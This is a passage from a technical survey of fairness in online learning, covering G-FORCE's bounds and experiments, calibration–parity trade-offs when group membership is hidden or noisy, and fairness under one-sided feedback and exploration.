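The learner tries to choose probabilities $q$ that meet three conditions: the cross-instance costs add equally to both groups' false positive rates, they add equally to both groups' false negative rates, and they sum to zero. There may be no $q$ that meets all three, so the learner minimizes a weighted sum of the squared deviations. A user can set the weights to favor fairness or accuracy. As people arrive, the learner updates its estimates of the group sizes, base rates and costs, and recalculates $q$.

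Keeping a set of weights for each outcome can make G-FORCE ignore an accurate rule. A predictor loses weight in the positive set only when it refuses someone who would have repaid, so a rule that approves everybody never loses any. Suppose a lender has that rule, a rule that refuses everybody, and a third that is right for 95% of the applicants who would repay and 95% of those who would not. The weight in the positive sets eventually concentrates on the rule that approves everybody, and the weight in the negative sets on the rule that refuses everybody. G-FORCE would then approve each applicant with a probability that depends only on the group, whereas an ordinary shared learner, or separate learners, would find the accurate rule.

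### What the bound guarantees

For people who arrive at random, the paper's bound on the gap in false positive rates after a long run is

$$|\text{FPR}_A - \text{FPR}_B| \;\le\; \big|\,(1+\eta-\gamma)\,\text{FPR}^* + (1+\eta)\,\kappa + Q\,\big|, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\ln(1-\eta)}{\ln(1-\eta-\eta^2)} .$$

$\text{FPR}^*$ is the lowest false positive rate that any predictor reaches in either group, $\kappa$ is the largest gap between the groups for any single predictor, and $Q$ is the difference between the amounts that the cross-instance costs add to the two groups' rates. A bound of the same form applies to false negatives.

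The first two terms don't shrink as more people arrive. With a very small learning rate, $\gamma$ is close to 1 and the bound is close to $\kappa + Q$. Even if the learner makes $Q$ zero, the bound guarantees only that the learner is about as fair as its least fair predictor. A shared learner that settles on one predictor already meets that standard.

Total loss has a bound too. For $d$ predictors and any predictor $f$,

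$$L \le (1+\eta)L_f + \frac{4\ln d}{\eta} + \text{total cross-instance cost}.$$

The last term can grow in proportion to the number of people, as it does in the example with the rule that approves everybody, so G-FORCE isn't a no-regret learner in general.

### Four predictors, each perfect for one kind of person

The paper also tests G-FORCE on simulated people, alongside a shared learner and separate learners for the two groups. In the main setting, 90% of people belong to group A, 70% of group A are positive and 30% of group B are positive. There are four predictors. Each is always right about one combination of group and outcome, and right half the time about everyone else. The table gives the average gaps, in percentage points, over 100 runs of 10,000 people, for this setting and four others in which only group B's base rate differs:

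| Share of B positive | False positive gap: shared | Separate | G-FORCE | False negative gap: shared | Separate | G-FORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 | 49.4 | 30.5 | 47.3 | 50.9 | 30.4 |
| 30% | 1.8 | 48.7 | 18.2 | 49.0 | 48.6 | 19.4 |
| 40% | 2.6 | 47.5 | 14.8 | 50.8 | 48.8 | 14.6 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 28.3 | 11.0 | 48.8 | 29.6 | 11.1 |
| 60% | 1.1 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 49.5 | 2.2 | 4.6 |

In the 30% row, separate learners have the same false negative gap as the shared learner and a false positive gap of almost 49 points that the shared learner doesn't have. The reason is easiest to see from the error rates that each learner approaches in the long run:

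| | Share of all arrivals | Error rate, shared learner | Error rate, separate learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, positive | 63% | 0% | 0% |
| A, negative | 27% | 50% | 50% |
| B, positive | 3% | 50% | 50% |
| B, negative | 7% | 50% | 0% |

The shared learner follows the predictor that is perfect for group A's positives, because they make up most of the arrivals. Group A's separate learner does the same. Most of group B is negative, so its separate learner follows the predictor that is perfect for group B's negatives, and their error rate falls from 50% to zero. Error rates for everyone else stay the same. The false positive gap therefore widens only because predictions for group B improve. Group B's overall error rate falls from 50% to 15%, the same as group A's.

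When 60% of group B are positive, its learner instead follows the predictor that is always right on group B's positives. Both groups then have a false negative rate of zero and a false positive rate of 50%, so both gaps nearly vanish. The shared learner still follows the predictor suited to group A, and its false negative gap stays at about 50 points. When exactly 50% of group B are positive, its two best predictors are equally accurate, and which one its learner follows depends on chance. The gaps then vary between runs with a standard deviation of 16 points.

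These results don't test Theorem 1, because the predictors are far from fair in isolation. Each has a 50-point gap in one of the two error rates. The shared learner's false negative gap comes from the predictor it follows, so a lender that used that predictor alone would have the same gap.

The simulation shows how much the learner can gain from seeing the group. In the 30% setting, the learner could follow the predictor that is perfect on A's positives for arrivals from group A, and the one that is perfect on B's positives for arrivals from group B. This would satisfy equalized odds with an overall error rate of 17%, compared with 18.5% for the best single predictor. So equalized odds and low regret are compatible here, unlike in Theorem 2.

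A learner that can't see the group and follows one predictor at a time could satisfy equalized odds only by mixing predictors the same way for everyone. The best such mixture has an error rate of 33.5%, about twice as high. These figures follow from the simulation's design, and the paper doesn't report them.

Separate learners miss the 17% solution because it is less accurate for group B, raising that group's error rate from 15% to 35%. Whether the solution is an improvement depends on the consequences of the errors. In lending, creditworthy people in group B would no longer face a 50% chance of refusal, but half of the group's other applicants would get loans they couldn't repay.

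G-FORCE reduces both gaps substantially when group B's base rate is below 50%, but at 60% it does slightly worse than separate learners. The design also explains why its two gaps are nearly equal in every row. Each set of weights settles on the predictor that is perfect for it, so picking the wrong set leads to an error half the time. In each group, the false negative rate is therefore half the probability of picking the negative set, and the false positive rate is half the probability of picking the positive set. Gaps of about 19 points mean that the probability of picking the positive set differs by almost 40 points between the groups. If that probability were the same for both groups, both gaps would disappear.

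A mistake in the paper may partly explain why G-FORCE doesn't find this solution. Picking the positive set for someone who turns out negative can cause a false positive, and the paper's regret bound counts the loss that way. But its fairness bound and the equations for choosing $q$ use the loss from picking the negative set instead. The paper doesn't make clear whether the code has the same mistake.

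### Adult, COMPAS and German Credit

The real-data experiment compares G-FORCE with separate learners but includes no shared learner, so it can't show whether using the group helped. It uses the five ordinary classifiers and three datasets described earlier (Adult is the one on US incomes). The table gives gaps in percentage points, with the spread across runs:

| | Adult | COMPAS | German Credit |
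|---|---|---|---|
| People in the online test | 24,421 | 1,584 | 300 |
| False positive gap, single classifiers | 2.2 to 4.7 | 15.0 to 24.0 | 0 to 47.1 |
| False positive gap, separate learners | 5 ± 1 | 20 ± 4 | 40 ± 13 |
| False positive gap, G-FORCE | 4 ± 1 | 18 ± 3 | 32 ± 15 |
| False negative gap, single classifiers | 2.6 to 21.4 | 24.0 to 34.0 | 0 to 77.0 |
| False negative gap, separate learners | 17 ± 2 | 27 ± 4 | 21 ± 8 |
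| False negative gap, G-FORCE | 8 ± 1 | 25 ± 4 | 18 ± 1 |

Only one difference is clearly larger than the spread. On Adult, G-FORCE halves the false negative gap, and average regret rises from about 0 to about 0.01 per person. According to the paper, COMPAS and German Credit have too few examples for a firm conclusion.

The spread also understates the uncertainty. It comes from running the algorithm on the same people in different random orders, 1,000 times for the two smaller datasets and 10 times for Adult, so it doesn't show how much the results would change with different people. In the German data, only about 22 people in the smaller group are positive, so one person can change that group's false negative rate by about 4.5 percentage points.

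The classifiers were already unfair, so this experiment doesn't test the theorems about fair predictors either. On COMPAS, neither method got below the smallest false negative gap of any single classifier. On Adult, one classifier, a linear support vector machine, had gaps of 2.2 and 2.6 points by itself, smaller than G-FORCE's, though it may have been less accurate.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

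Newer experiments support the idea of keeping track of groups and outcomes together, but they don't offer a clean comparison of group-aware and group-unaware learners. The closest is by Lammers, Vaquet and Hammer (2025), in *Continuous Fair SMOTE*. They trained classifiers on streams in which positive outcomes are rare, and made up for the shortage by generating artificial examples. One method, C-SMOTE, balances only the two outcomes. Their own method, CFSMOTE, balances all four combinations of sex and outcome. They tested both on Adult and on a larger census dataset, KDD Census, each in ten random orders:

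| | False negative gap, Adult | False positive gap, Adult | False negative gap, KDD | False positive gap, KDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing outcomes only | 12.2 | 22.3 | 9.0 | 7.1 |
| Balancing sex and outcome | 3.0 | 12.4 | 1.3 | 3.3 |

Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on positives and on negatives, fell from 78.4% to 76.1% on Adult but rose from 78.8% to 80.1% on KDD Census. The improvement in fairness is large, but the balancing may not account for all of it, because CFSMOTE also discards any training example whose prediction would change if the person's sex were different. The classifier can use sex as an input under both methods, so the experiment compares two ways of training a group-aware learner.

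Lammers and colleagues also tested FABBOO, an earlier method that shifts its decision boundary to equalize one chosen measure. When they set it to equalize false negative rates on Adult, the false negative gap fell to 1.8 points, but a false positive gap of 8.5 points remained. When they set it to satisfy demographic parity, it came within 0.2 points of parity, but the false negative gap was 18.4 points.

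Different base rates make this last conflict unavoidable. About 30% of the men in Adult have high incomes and about 11% of the women. If a predictor has the same error rates in both groups, a formula from Asiaee and Aryan implies that its approval rates differ by

$$(1 - \text{FNR} - \text{FPR}) \times (\text{difference in base rates}).$$

Demographic parity and equalized odds can both hold only if the base rates are equal or the predictor is no better than chance. On Adult, if both error rates are 20% in each group, the groups' positive prediction rates differ by about 12 points.

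This also affects how to read *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers*, by Inácio, Kokkinogenis and colleagues (2025). They simulated loan applications in 16 scenarios with different group sizes and amounts of prejudice, and trained several classifiers on small batches of applicants as they arrived. A classifier trained to satisfy equalized odds was fairer than an unconstrained one in nearly all scenarios, but less accurate in all of them. It ranked second in fairness to a classifier trained for demographic parity in 15 of the 16. That ranking isn't surprising, because the fairness score combined the gap in approval rates with the gap in true positive rates, and left out false positives. A classifier with equal error rates would still have scored badly if the groups' base rates differed.

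Inácio and colleagues also used different kinds of model for the constrained and unconstrained classifiers, so some of the difference may come from the kind of model rather than the fairness constraint. In 12 of the scenarios, the "true" outcomes included a penalty for the disadvantaged group. Equal error rates in those scenarios mean only that a classifier reproduces prejudiced decisions equally well for both groups.

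*Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* (2025) adds a correction for each group to predictions on the COMPAS dataset, which drives the average difference between prediction and outcome toward zero in every group. Overestimates and underestimates can cancel out in this average, so it doesn't show whether false negative or false positive rates are equal across groups.

Kher and colleagues use the group in a more limited way. Their learner records results by group but looks for one classifier for everyone, so it never applies a lenient rule to one group and a strict rule to the other. It scores each classifier as its accuracy minus $\lambda$ times its fairness gap, where the user chooses $\lambda$, and tries classifiers until it can identify the best scorer with confidence. In streams of 50,000 people drawn at random from Adult, with all the emphasis on fairness, the classifiers it chose had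 an average gap 2.4 points larger than the fairest available classifier's. When classifiers were chosen in rotation, the difference was 9.3 points.

Those gaps were in approval rates. The paper explains how to use equalized odds, but its main tests don't use it. The learner would need a separate count for each combination of group and outcome, and would have to wait for each outcome before updating its estimate of fairness. It would also learn slowly about rare combinations, because it observes only the prediction of the classifier it chose. If 3% of arrivals were creditworthy members of group B, as in the G-FORCE simulation, 10,000 applicants would provide about 300 observations for estimating that group's false negative rate, divided among all the classifiers.

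## What can a learner achieve if it sees the group only after predicting?

A lender that doesn't know applicants' race when it decides may learn it later, for example from a survey. It can then measure its error rates for each group, which a group-unaware learner can't do. This doesn't help in the stream used to prove Theorem 1, because the groups arrive in random order and the learner sees nothing about an applicant before it chooses a predictor. Even if it knows the groups of all past applicants, its probability of choosing each predictor can't depend on the current applicant's group. The proof relies only on this, so the gap of almost 3/8 in false negative rates remains. Blum and colleagues don't state this extension, but every step of their proof carries over.

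To do better, the learner needs other features that carry some information about the group. Chzhen and colleagues work out how much such features help when people arrive at random and an adversary chooses the outcomes.

### Steering several averages at once

Their tool is approachability, a theory David Blackwell introduced in 1956. Each round produces a vector of payoffs, with one entry for each quantity the learner tracks, and the learner tries to steer the average vector into a target set $C$. The set is approachable if some strategy makes the distance between the average vector and $C$ shrink to zero whatever the adversary does. For demographic parity, the learner tracks the average forecast in group A and the average forecast in group B, and $C$ contains all pairs of averages that are nearly equal.

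The strategy repeats three steps:

1. The learner finds the point of $C$ that is nearest to its current averages.
2. It sees the new person's features and chooses its probabilities so as to push the averages toward that point as strongly as it can, assuming the worst about the outcome.
3. It finds out the person's payoffs and group, then updates the averages and its estimate of how common each combination of features is in each group.

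This works for a closed, convex target set exactly when

$$\text{for every rule } q \text{ of the adversary there is a policy } p \text{ with } \mathbb{E}[m(p,q)] \in C,$$

where $m$ is the vector of payoffs. In other words, if the adversary announced in advance how it would choose outcomes, the learner would have to be able to meet all its goals on average. A real adversary announces nothing, but the theorem shows that the learner can then still meet the goals in the long run.

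If the condition fails, the adversary can choose one rule against which the learner has no good policy and repeat it in every round. The failures below therefore occur even when people and outcomes all come from one fixed distribution, unlike those in Theorems 1 and 2, which depend on the order of arrival.

When the condition holds, the distance to the target shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$, plus a term for errors in estimating the distribution, which shrinks at the same rate if the number of feature combinations is limited. *Small Total-Cost Constraints in Contextual Bandits with Knapsacks, with Application to Fairness* (Chzhen, Giraud and Li, 2023) studies how tight a fairness limit can be in a related problem, where the learner has to keep the groups' average costs equal. Earlier methods needed a total allowance of order $T^{3/4}$ or more, while the paper's method needs roughly $\sqrt{T}$. Over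 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, this reduces the allowance from 1,000 to 100, or from an average of 0.1 per round to 0.01.

### Low regret in each group

A group-aware learner can keep regret low in every group by running separate copies. A learner that sees the group afterwards could update separate copies too, but it wouldn't know which one to follow. In their Proposition 1, Chzhen and colleagues prove that it can still have vanishing regret in each group, compared with the best fixed action for that group, in two situations:

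- The group is irrelevant. Payoffs don't depend on it directly, and the adversary doesn't see it when choosing outcomes.
- The other features reveal the group, because no combination of features occurs in both groups.

Two counterexamples show that the learner can fail outside these situations. In the first, the right action depends on the group, as it would for a clinic with two drugs that each worked for only one group. In the second, the outcome depends on the group. In lending, this would mean that everyone in group A repays and everyone in group B defaults. Approving everyone is then perfect for group A, and refusing everyone is perfect for group B. But the lender has to treat applicants with the same features alike, so it can't match both rules if some combination of features occurs in both groups.

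The size of the failure depends on how different the groups' features are. The total variation distance $V$ measures this:

$$V = \max_E \, \big|\,P(\text{features in } E \mid A) - P(\text{features in } E \mid B)\,\big| ,$$

where $E$ ranges over all sets of feature combinations. If $V = 0$, the features carry no information about the group, and if $V = 1$, they reveal it completely. For example, suppose the lender sees only whether an applicant owns a home, and 65% of group A and 35% of group B do. Then $V = 0.3$. With groups of equal size, the best guess of an applicant's group is right with probability $(1+V)/2$, or 65% of the time.

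In the second counterexample, this lender errs on 35% of each group if it approves homeowners and refuses renters. No policy can make the two groups' error rates add up to less than $1 - V$, or 70%, because their approval rates can't differ by more than $V$. Yet each group has a fixed rule that makes no errors.

But more informative features don't always help. Chzhen and colleagues also consider a learner that must have low regret overall and equal error rates across groups. Suppose all homeowners default, and so do slightly more than half of renters, whatever their group. A no-regret learner has to refuse everyone. It is then right about every homeowner but wrong about almost half of renters, so its error rate is about 17.5% in group A and 32.5% in group B. The gap is about $V/2$, and it would rise to almost 50 percentage points if everyone in group A owned a home and nobody in group B did.

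Knowing the group is not enough for equal error rates. Theorem 3 also requires each predictor to be fair in isolation, but here the rule that refuses everyone errs more often on group B. Chzhen and colleagues obtain a version of Theorem 3 for a group-aware learner by assuming that every fixed action has nearly equal average payoffs in the two groups. They call this "a heavy assumption, of limited interest", because it must hold however the adversary behaves.

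### Calibration against demographic parity

The paper's main trade-off is between calibration within each group and demographic parity, which here means equal average forecasts for the two groups. A group's calibration error is based on the absolute difference, for each forecast value, between the sum of the forecasts and the number of positive outcomes among members who received that forecast. The error is the sum of these differences divided by the size of the group. The errors below are totals for the two groups. If everyone in group A repays, everyone in group B defaults and the learner always forecasts 50%, the total is $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$.

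Calibration for the population as a whole is easy to combine with parity. The learner can forecast the overall repayment rate for every applicant, which is calibrated, treats the groups equally and gives no help in telling applicants apart. Within groups, this fails as soon as repayment rates differ. A group's average forecast can't be further from its actual rate of positive outcomes than its calibration error, so

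$$\text{calibration error} + \text{parity gap} \;\ge\; \text{difference in base rates}.$$

In the Adult data, the base rates of men and women differ by about 0.19, so any learner's calibration error and parity gap must add up to at least that much, whether or not the learner sees the person's sex.

In the worst case, the base rates can differ by much more. An adversary that sees the group can make everyone in group A positive and everyone in group B negative, which is a difference of 1. If outcomes depend on the group only through the other features, the base rates can't differ by more than $V$. Chzhen and colleagues prove that the learner can match these limits. If it keeps the parity gap at or below $\delta$, where $\delta$ lies between 0 and $V$, the lowest calibration error it can guarantee is, apart from a small rounding error,

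- $1 - \delta$ if outcomes can depend directly on the group,
- $V - \delta$ if they depend on it only through the features.

A parity gap larger than $V$ is impossible for a learner that sees only the features, so allowing one doesn't help. The table gives the lowest calibration error for the homeownership example and for a learner that sees the group, which is the case $V = 1$:

| Largest parity gap allowed | $V=0.3$, outcomes depend directly on group | $V=0.3$, outcomes depend only on features | Group known, $V=1$ |
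|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |

The 0.7 figure comes from the case where all of group A repays and all of group B defaults. The lender does best by forecasting 100% for homeowners and 0% for renters. These forecasts are wrong for the 35% of group A who rent and the 35% of group B who own, and they already produce the largest possible parity gap.

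If instead all homeowners repay and all renters default, regardless of group, the same forecasts are perfectly calibrated, with a parity gap of 0.3. The learner can reduce the gap by tossing a coin for each applicant and forecasting 65%, group A's repayment rate, whenever it lands heads. The gap then falls to 0.15 and the calibration error rises to 0.15, all of it in group B.

Direct dependence on the group does less harm when it is weaker. Suppose 90% of homeowners and 60% of renters in group A repay, compared with 70% and 40% in group B. Without seeing the group, the learner can achieve a calibration error of 0.14 at best, by forecasting 90% for every homeowner and 40% for every renter. These forecasts are correct for the larger group in each case, but 20 percentage points too high for group B's homeowners and 20 points too low for group A's renters. In general, if the repayment rates of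 otherwise identical applicants from the two groups differ by 20 points, the error can be as low as $0.2 \times (1 - V)$ when the learner forecasts the rate of whichever group is more common among those applicants.

A learner that sees the group can forecast all four rates correctly, which removes the calibration error that comes from not knowing whom the forecast is about. Calibration still conflicts with parity because the base rates differ. In the last column of the table, every reduction in the parity gap still adds the same amount to the calibration error.

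The learner doesn't know $V$ or the group sizes at the start, so it can't know exactly which target it can reach. Chzhen and colleagues solve this by estimating the target set from the groups seen so far and revising the estimate at rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. They prove the trade-offs only for two groups, and the general strategy gets slower as the number of groups grows.

### The best rule guesses the group

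Research on fixed data shows what an optimal rule does when it can't see the group. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*, set the two cases side by side, using formulas that go back to earlier work. Write $c$ for the repayment probability above which a loan is worthwhile, $\lambda$ for the weight on demographic parity, and $r$ for group A's share of applicants. With a penalty on the difference in approval rates, the best classifier approves an applicant whose repayment probability exceeds

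$$c + \lambda\,(g - r),$$

where $g$ is 1 for group A and 0 for group B. If the classifier can't see the group, the formula stays the same, except that $g$ becomes the probability that someone with these features belongs to group A, and the repayment probability also has to come from the features alone.

With $c = 50\%$, $\lambda = 0.2$ and groups of equal size, a group-aware lender requires a repayment probability of 60% from group A and 40% from group B. A lender that sees only homeownership requires 53% from homeowners and 47% from renters. The same $\lambda$ therefore gives a much weaker correction, and that correction depends on a feature that only partly matches group membership.

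The same pattern holds for equal opportunity, where the relevant quantity is the probability that a person with these features who would repay belongs to the group. Yang and colleagues found that with several sensitive features, such as race and sex, the threshold depends on a weighted sum of membership probabilities. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) derives both versions for decisions with more than two options.

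Guessing the group can be unfair to individuals within it. Suppose the lender in the example also sees income, which doesn't affect the guess about the group. A homeowner from group B with a 52% chance of repaying is refused under the 53% threshold, while a renter from group B with a 48% chance gets a loan. Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, study the most accurate numerical forecast that satisfies exact demographic parity. They prove that the forecast never changes the order of people within a group if it can use the group, but generally does if it has to rely on an estimate of the group. Features unrelated to the outcome can then affect a person's forecast just because they help identify the group, which Divol and Gaucher describe as "indirectly implementing disparate treatment". Hiding the group from the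 learner therefore doesn't ensure that the group has no influence.

### Why a good guess can still fail

A simpler method is to guess each person's group and then apply a group-aware correction as if the guess were true. Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, show with a small example that this can leave a large gap. There are two groups of equal size, and each person has a score between 0 and 1 that equals the outcome:

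| Score | Share of group A | Share of group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 80% | 0% |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0% | 60% |
| 0.75 to 1 | 20% | 40% |

The best guess is group A for scores up to 0.5 and group B above that, which is right for 90% of people. The correction adds 0.3 to scores in the guessed group A and subtracts 0.2 from those in the guessed group B. The forecasts in both guessed groups then spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.8, so parity seems perfect. But 40% of the real group A and 60% of the real group B receive a forecast in the lower half of that range.

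The correction helps by cutting the difference in average forecasts from 0.35 to 0.05, although it also reverses the direction. But the errors in the guess are systematic, because the rule mistakes the highest-scoring members of group A for members of group B.

Generali Lince and colleagues' method uses the probability of group membership instead of a yes-or-no guess, and chooses forecasts that equalize the real groups. They tested it by predicting first-year grades for 20,649 law students and violent crime in 1,994 US communities. Its results were close to those of a group-aware method, while the method that relied on guessed groups did worse. Its performance depends on how accurately it estimates the probabilities.

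### Noisy and missing labels

A lender may also have an unreliable group label before it decides. Generali Lince and colleagues treat such a label as one more feature, which places the learner somewhere between seeing the group and not seeing it, at a point given by the total variation distance $V$. If the label is wrong for a random fraction $f$ of each group and no other feature is useful, then $V = 1 - 2f$. A label that is wrong 10% of the time gives $V = 0.8$. If the learner finds out the true group afterwards, it can therefore guarantee a worst-case calibration error of 0.2, compared with 0.7 in the homeownership example.

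If some of the group labels that arrive after prediction are wrong, the learner mismeasures its own fairness. When the groups are the same size and the mistakes are random, the gap it records is $1 - 2f$ times the real gap, where $f$ is the fraction of labels that are wrong. If 30% of the labels are wrong, a recorded gap of 4 percentage points means a real gap of 10. Labels missing at random do less harm, because they reduce the number of observations but don't put anyone in the wrong group.

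Some methods need group labels only during training. *FairSplit* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network to separate information about the group from the information it uses for prediction. The paper proves a limit on the gap between the groups' average outputs, which gets tighter as the information used for prediction depends less on the group. If some of the group labels used in training are wrong, the limit applies to the labelled groups, not the real ones.

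In practice, group labels are seldom missing at random. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) surveys the reasons, which include privacy law and people's reluctance to disclose their group. Some job applicants, for example, withhold their gender in fields dominated by the opposite sex because they fear discrimination. If they are right to fear it, a learner that measures its error rates only on people who disclose their gender may leave out the applicants it treats worst. Wang and colleagues also warn that a feature only weakly linked to the group can make bias look smaller or larger than it is.

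When no group labels are available, the learner has to infer the groups from the other features. *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) does this with a mixture model, which sorts people into clusters and gives each person a probability of belonging to each one. It then limits how strongly the predictions may depend on those probabilities. This protects the real groups only if the clusters correspond to them, which a lender can't check without labels.

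## What changes when the learner's decisions determine which outcomes it sees?

The learner in the earlier sections sees the outcome of every prediction, but lenders and employers see outcomes only for the people they accept. Under this one-sided feedback, a learner that underestimates a group can keep doing so indefinitely. To correct the mistake, it has to accept some people its current estimates would lead it to reject.

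### Why a low estimate lasts

A lender that overestimates how likely a group is to repay sees the defaults and revises its estimate, but one that underestimates the group refuses its applications and so gets no new evidence with which to correct the estimate.

Suppose 80% of applicants in each group repay, and a loan is worthwhile if the chance of repayment is at least 70%. The lender keeps separate records for the two groups. It makes 100 trial loans to group A and 10 to group B, then keeps lending to a group only if at least 70% of its trial borrowers repaid. The chance that it wrongly stops lending is about 0.6% for group A and 12% for group B, because ten loans are weak evidence. A shared record would make this mistake rare in both groups, but it would mislead the lender if the groups repaid at different rates.

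The lender's records can also hide unfairness. In the earlier table of 160 applicants, 80% of the borrowers in each group repaid. A real lender would see only those outcomes, which look equal, so it couldn't tell that it had refused a larger share of the creditworthy applicants in group B.

One response is to estimate the missing outcomes with a model. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) proves that naive ways of handling missing outcomes don't guarantee fairness. Its method estimates how much bias the model's estimates add to the measured gap and accounts for it. In partly simulated tests, the method was about as fair and accurate as a learner that saw every true outcome.

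The other response is to explore, which means sometimes choosing an action that looks worse in order to learn from it. Exploration always leaves someone worse off. The lender loses money on bad trial loans, and the borrowers who default may be left with debt and a damaged credit record. In medicine, the harm falls on the patients who receive the inferior treatment. Most of the benefit goes to people who arrive later.

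### Fairness in every round

In *Equal Opportunity in Online Classification with Partial Feedback*, Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues study how much a fairness requirement worsens the performance of a learner that has to explore. People arrive at random from one fixed but unknown distribution. The learner sees each person's features and group, draws a predictor at random from a mixture it chooses, and sees the outcome only if the prediction is positive.

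The mixture's false positive rates must be nearly equal across groups in every round. This is much stricter than Blum and colleagues' standard, which averages the rates over the whole run. The requirement also applies to the whole population's rates, which the learner doesn't know.

The predictors may use group membership. The main theorem assumes that the learner has one predictor that approves everyone in group A and no one else, and another that does the same for group B. The proof uses these two to offset differences between the groups. If a mixture of predictors approves 5 percentage points more of group A's defaulters than of group B's, the learner can close the gap by giving just under 5% probability to the predictor that approves only group B.

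To handle the missing outcomes, Bechavod and colleagues turn the problem into a contextual bandit, a standard problem in which the learner sees a person's features, chooses an action and observes the loss of that action only. A lender doesn't fit this description at first, because after a refusal it doesn't know its loss. The solution is to add 1 to the loss whenever the applicant is someone who would default, whatever the lender decides:

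| Decision and outcome | Ordinary loss | Adjusted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Approve, repays | 0 | 0 |
| Approve, defaults | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse, would have repaid | 1 | 1 |
| Refuse, would have defaulted | 0 | 1 |

Refusing an applicant now always gives a loss of 1, so the lender knows its loss without seeing the outcome. Every predictor's total loss rises by the number of applicants who would default, so the differences between predictors stay the same, and so does the regret.

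The algorithm first approves everyone for roughly $\sqrt{T}$ rounds. This exploration is fair because both groups have a false positive rate of 100%. The algorithm then uses the outcomes to rule out mixtures that look unfair and runs a bandit algorithm on the rest.

The trial period can't identify the fair mixtures exactly, so the learner needs some slack. If it competes with the best mixture whose gap is at most $\gamma$, it must itself be allowed a slightly larger gap, $\gamma + \beta$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the extra errors grow like $1/\beta^2$, but never fall below $\sqrt{T}$. For a million people, this gives:

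| Slack $\beta$ | Extra errors |
|---|---|
| 3.2 percentage points | 1,000 |
| 1 point | 10,000 |
| 0.3 points | 100,000 |
| 0.1 points | 1,000,000 (no useful guarantee) |

Bechavod and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this trade-off in general. In their proof, the learner has two good predictors that each err on about a quarter of people, plus two bad rules, approving everyone and refusing everyone, that each err on half. One good predictor is exactly fair, and the other has a gap of four times the slack. A tiny difference in the population determines which is which, and detecting it takes on the order of $1/\beta^2$ rounds. Until then, the learner can't safely give either good predictor much more than a quarter of the probability, so it has to use the two bad rules about half the time.

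They call the cost of fairness mild, which is reasonable when both groups are large. But the theorem assumes that the defaulters in each group make up a fixed share of the population, and its constants get worse as that share shrinks. Suppose the trial period lasts 1,000 rounds, 5% of applicants belong to group B, and 40% of those would default. The learner then estimates group B's false positive rate from about 20 people, with a standard error of up to 11 percentage points. Kher and colleagues, whose learner also has trouble with small groups, suggest exploring those groups more by trying several classifiers at a time, but leave this for future work.

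### Two bridges

*The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) shows that data generated by a majority can harm a minority as well as help it. The learner knows each person's group, and the same relation between options and rewards holds for everyone. One policy is therefore best for both groups, so any harm must come from how the learner explores.

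Minority regret is the part of total regret that falls on the minority. The group externality is the minority regret of an algorithm that serves the minority alone, minus its minority regret when it serves everyone. A negative value means the majority's presence makes the minority worse off.

In their example, a navigation service sends drivers over one of two bridges. The majority, 95% of drivers, can reach only the top bridge. Among the minority, 95% can reach only the bottom bridge, and the remaining 5% can use either. The service uses LinUCB, a common bandit algorithm based on optimism. LinUCB adds a bonus to each option's estimated reward, with larger bonuses for options it has tried less often, and picks the option with the highest total.

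Suppose a million drivers arrive, and the reward is 1 for arriving on time and 0 otherwise. The chance of arriving on time is 50% on the better bridge and 49.9% on the other (the paper sets the difference at $1/\sqrt{T}$). With the smallest bonus that the theorem allows, the numbers at the end of the run are roughly these:

| | Trips, top | Trips, bottom | Bonus, top | Bonus, bottom | Where drivers with a choice go |
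|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses the service | 950,000 | 50,000 | 0.008 | 0.033 | bottom |
| Only the minority uses it | 2,500 | 47,500 | 0.149 | 0.034 | top |

The bonuses differ by far more than 0.001, so they determine the route. If the top bridge is better, the majority's presence harms the minority. The service gets so much data on the top bridge from the majority that it sends drivers who have a choice to the bottom bridge, to learn more about that one. Minority regret then grows like $\sqrt{T}$, but would stay below a constant if the minority used the service alone. If the bottom bridge is better, the majority's presence helps, because minority regret stays below a constant when everyone uses the service but grows like $\sqrt{T}$ when only the minority does.

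A group-aware learner might try to avoid the harm by ignoring the majority's data, as separate copies do, but it would then lose the benefit of that data in the case where it helps. The learner can't tell which case it is in, because an average over 50,000 trips has a standard error of about 0.002, twice the difference between the bridges. Raghavan and colleagues prove that if the two cases are equally likely, every algorithm has an expected minority regret of at least order $\sqrt{T}$. So no algorithm can always come close to the better of LinUCB's two results.

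The harm in this example is tiny, however. Only 2,500 of the million drivers have a choice, and sending all of them the wrong way would cause just 2.5 extra late arrivals on average. The difference between the bridges also has to shrink as the run gets longer, which is why Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, call the example "somewhat pathological". They find that if the difference stays fixed, the presence of another group never makes a group worse off in the long run.

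### When varied data make exploration unnecessary

A greedy learner never explores and always picks the option that currently looks best. This spares people from serving as test cases, but the learner can get stuck with a bad option, like the lender that gave up on group B. Raghavan and colleagues show that a greedy learner does well if the data are varied enough.

The bridges are a hard case because crossing one gives the learner no information about the other. But suppose each option has features, such as the length and width of a road, and rewards depend on them linearly. If the learner has tried two options, it can estimate the reward of an option halfway between them by averaging their rewards. With data from a sufficiently varied set of options, it can also estimate the rewards of other options it has never tried.

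To guarantee this variety, Raghavan and colleagues add random noise with standard deviation $\rho$ to every feature of every option. Their greedy learner updates in batches, whose minimum length grows like $1/\rho^2$, apart from logarithms. Under these conditions:

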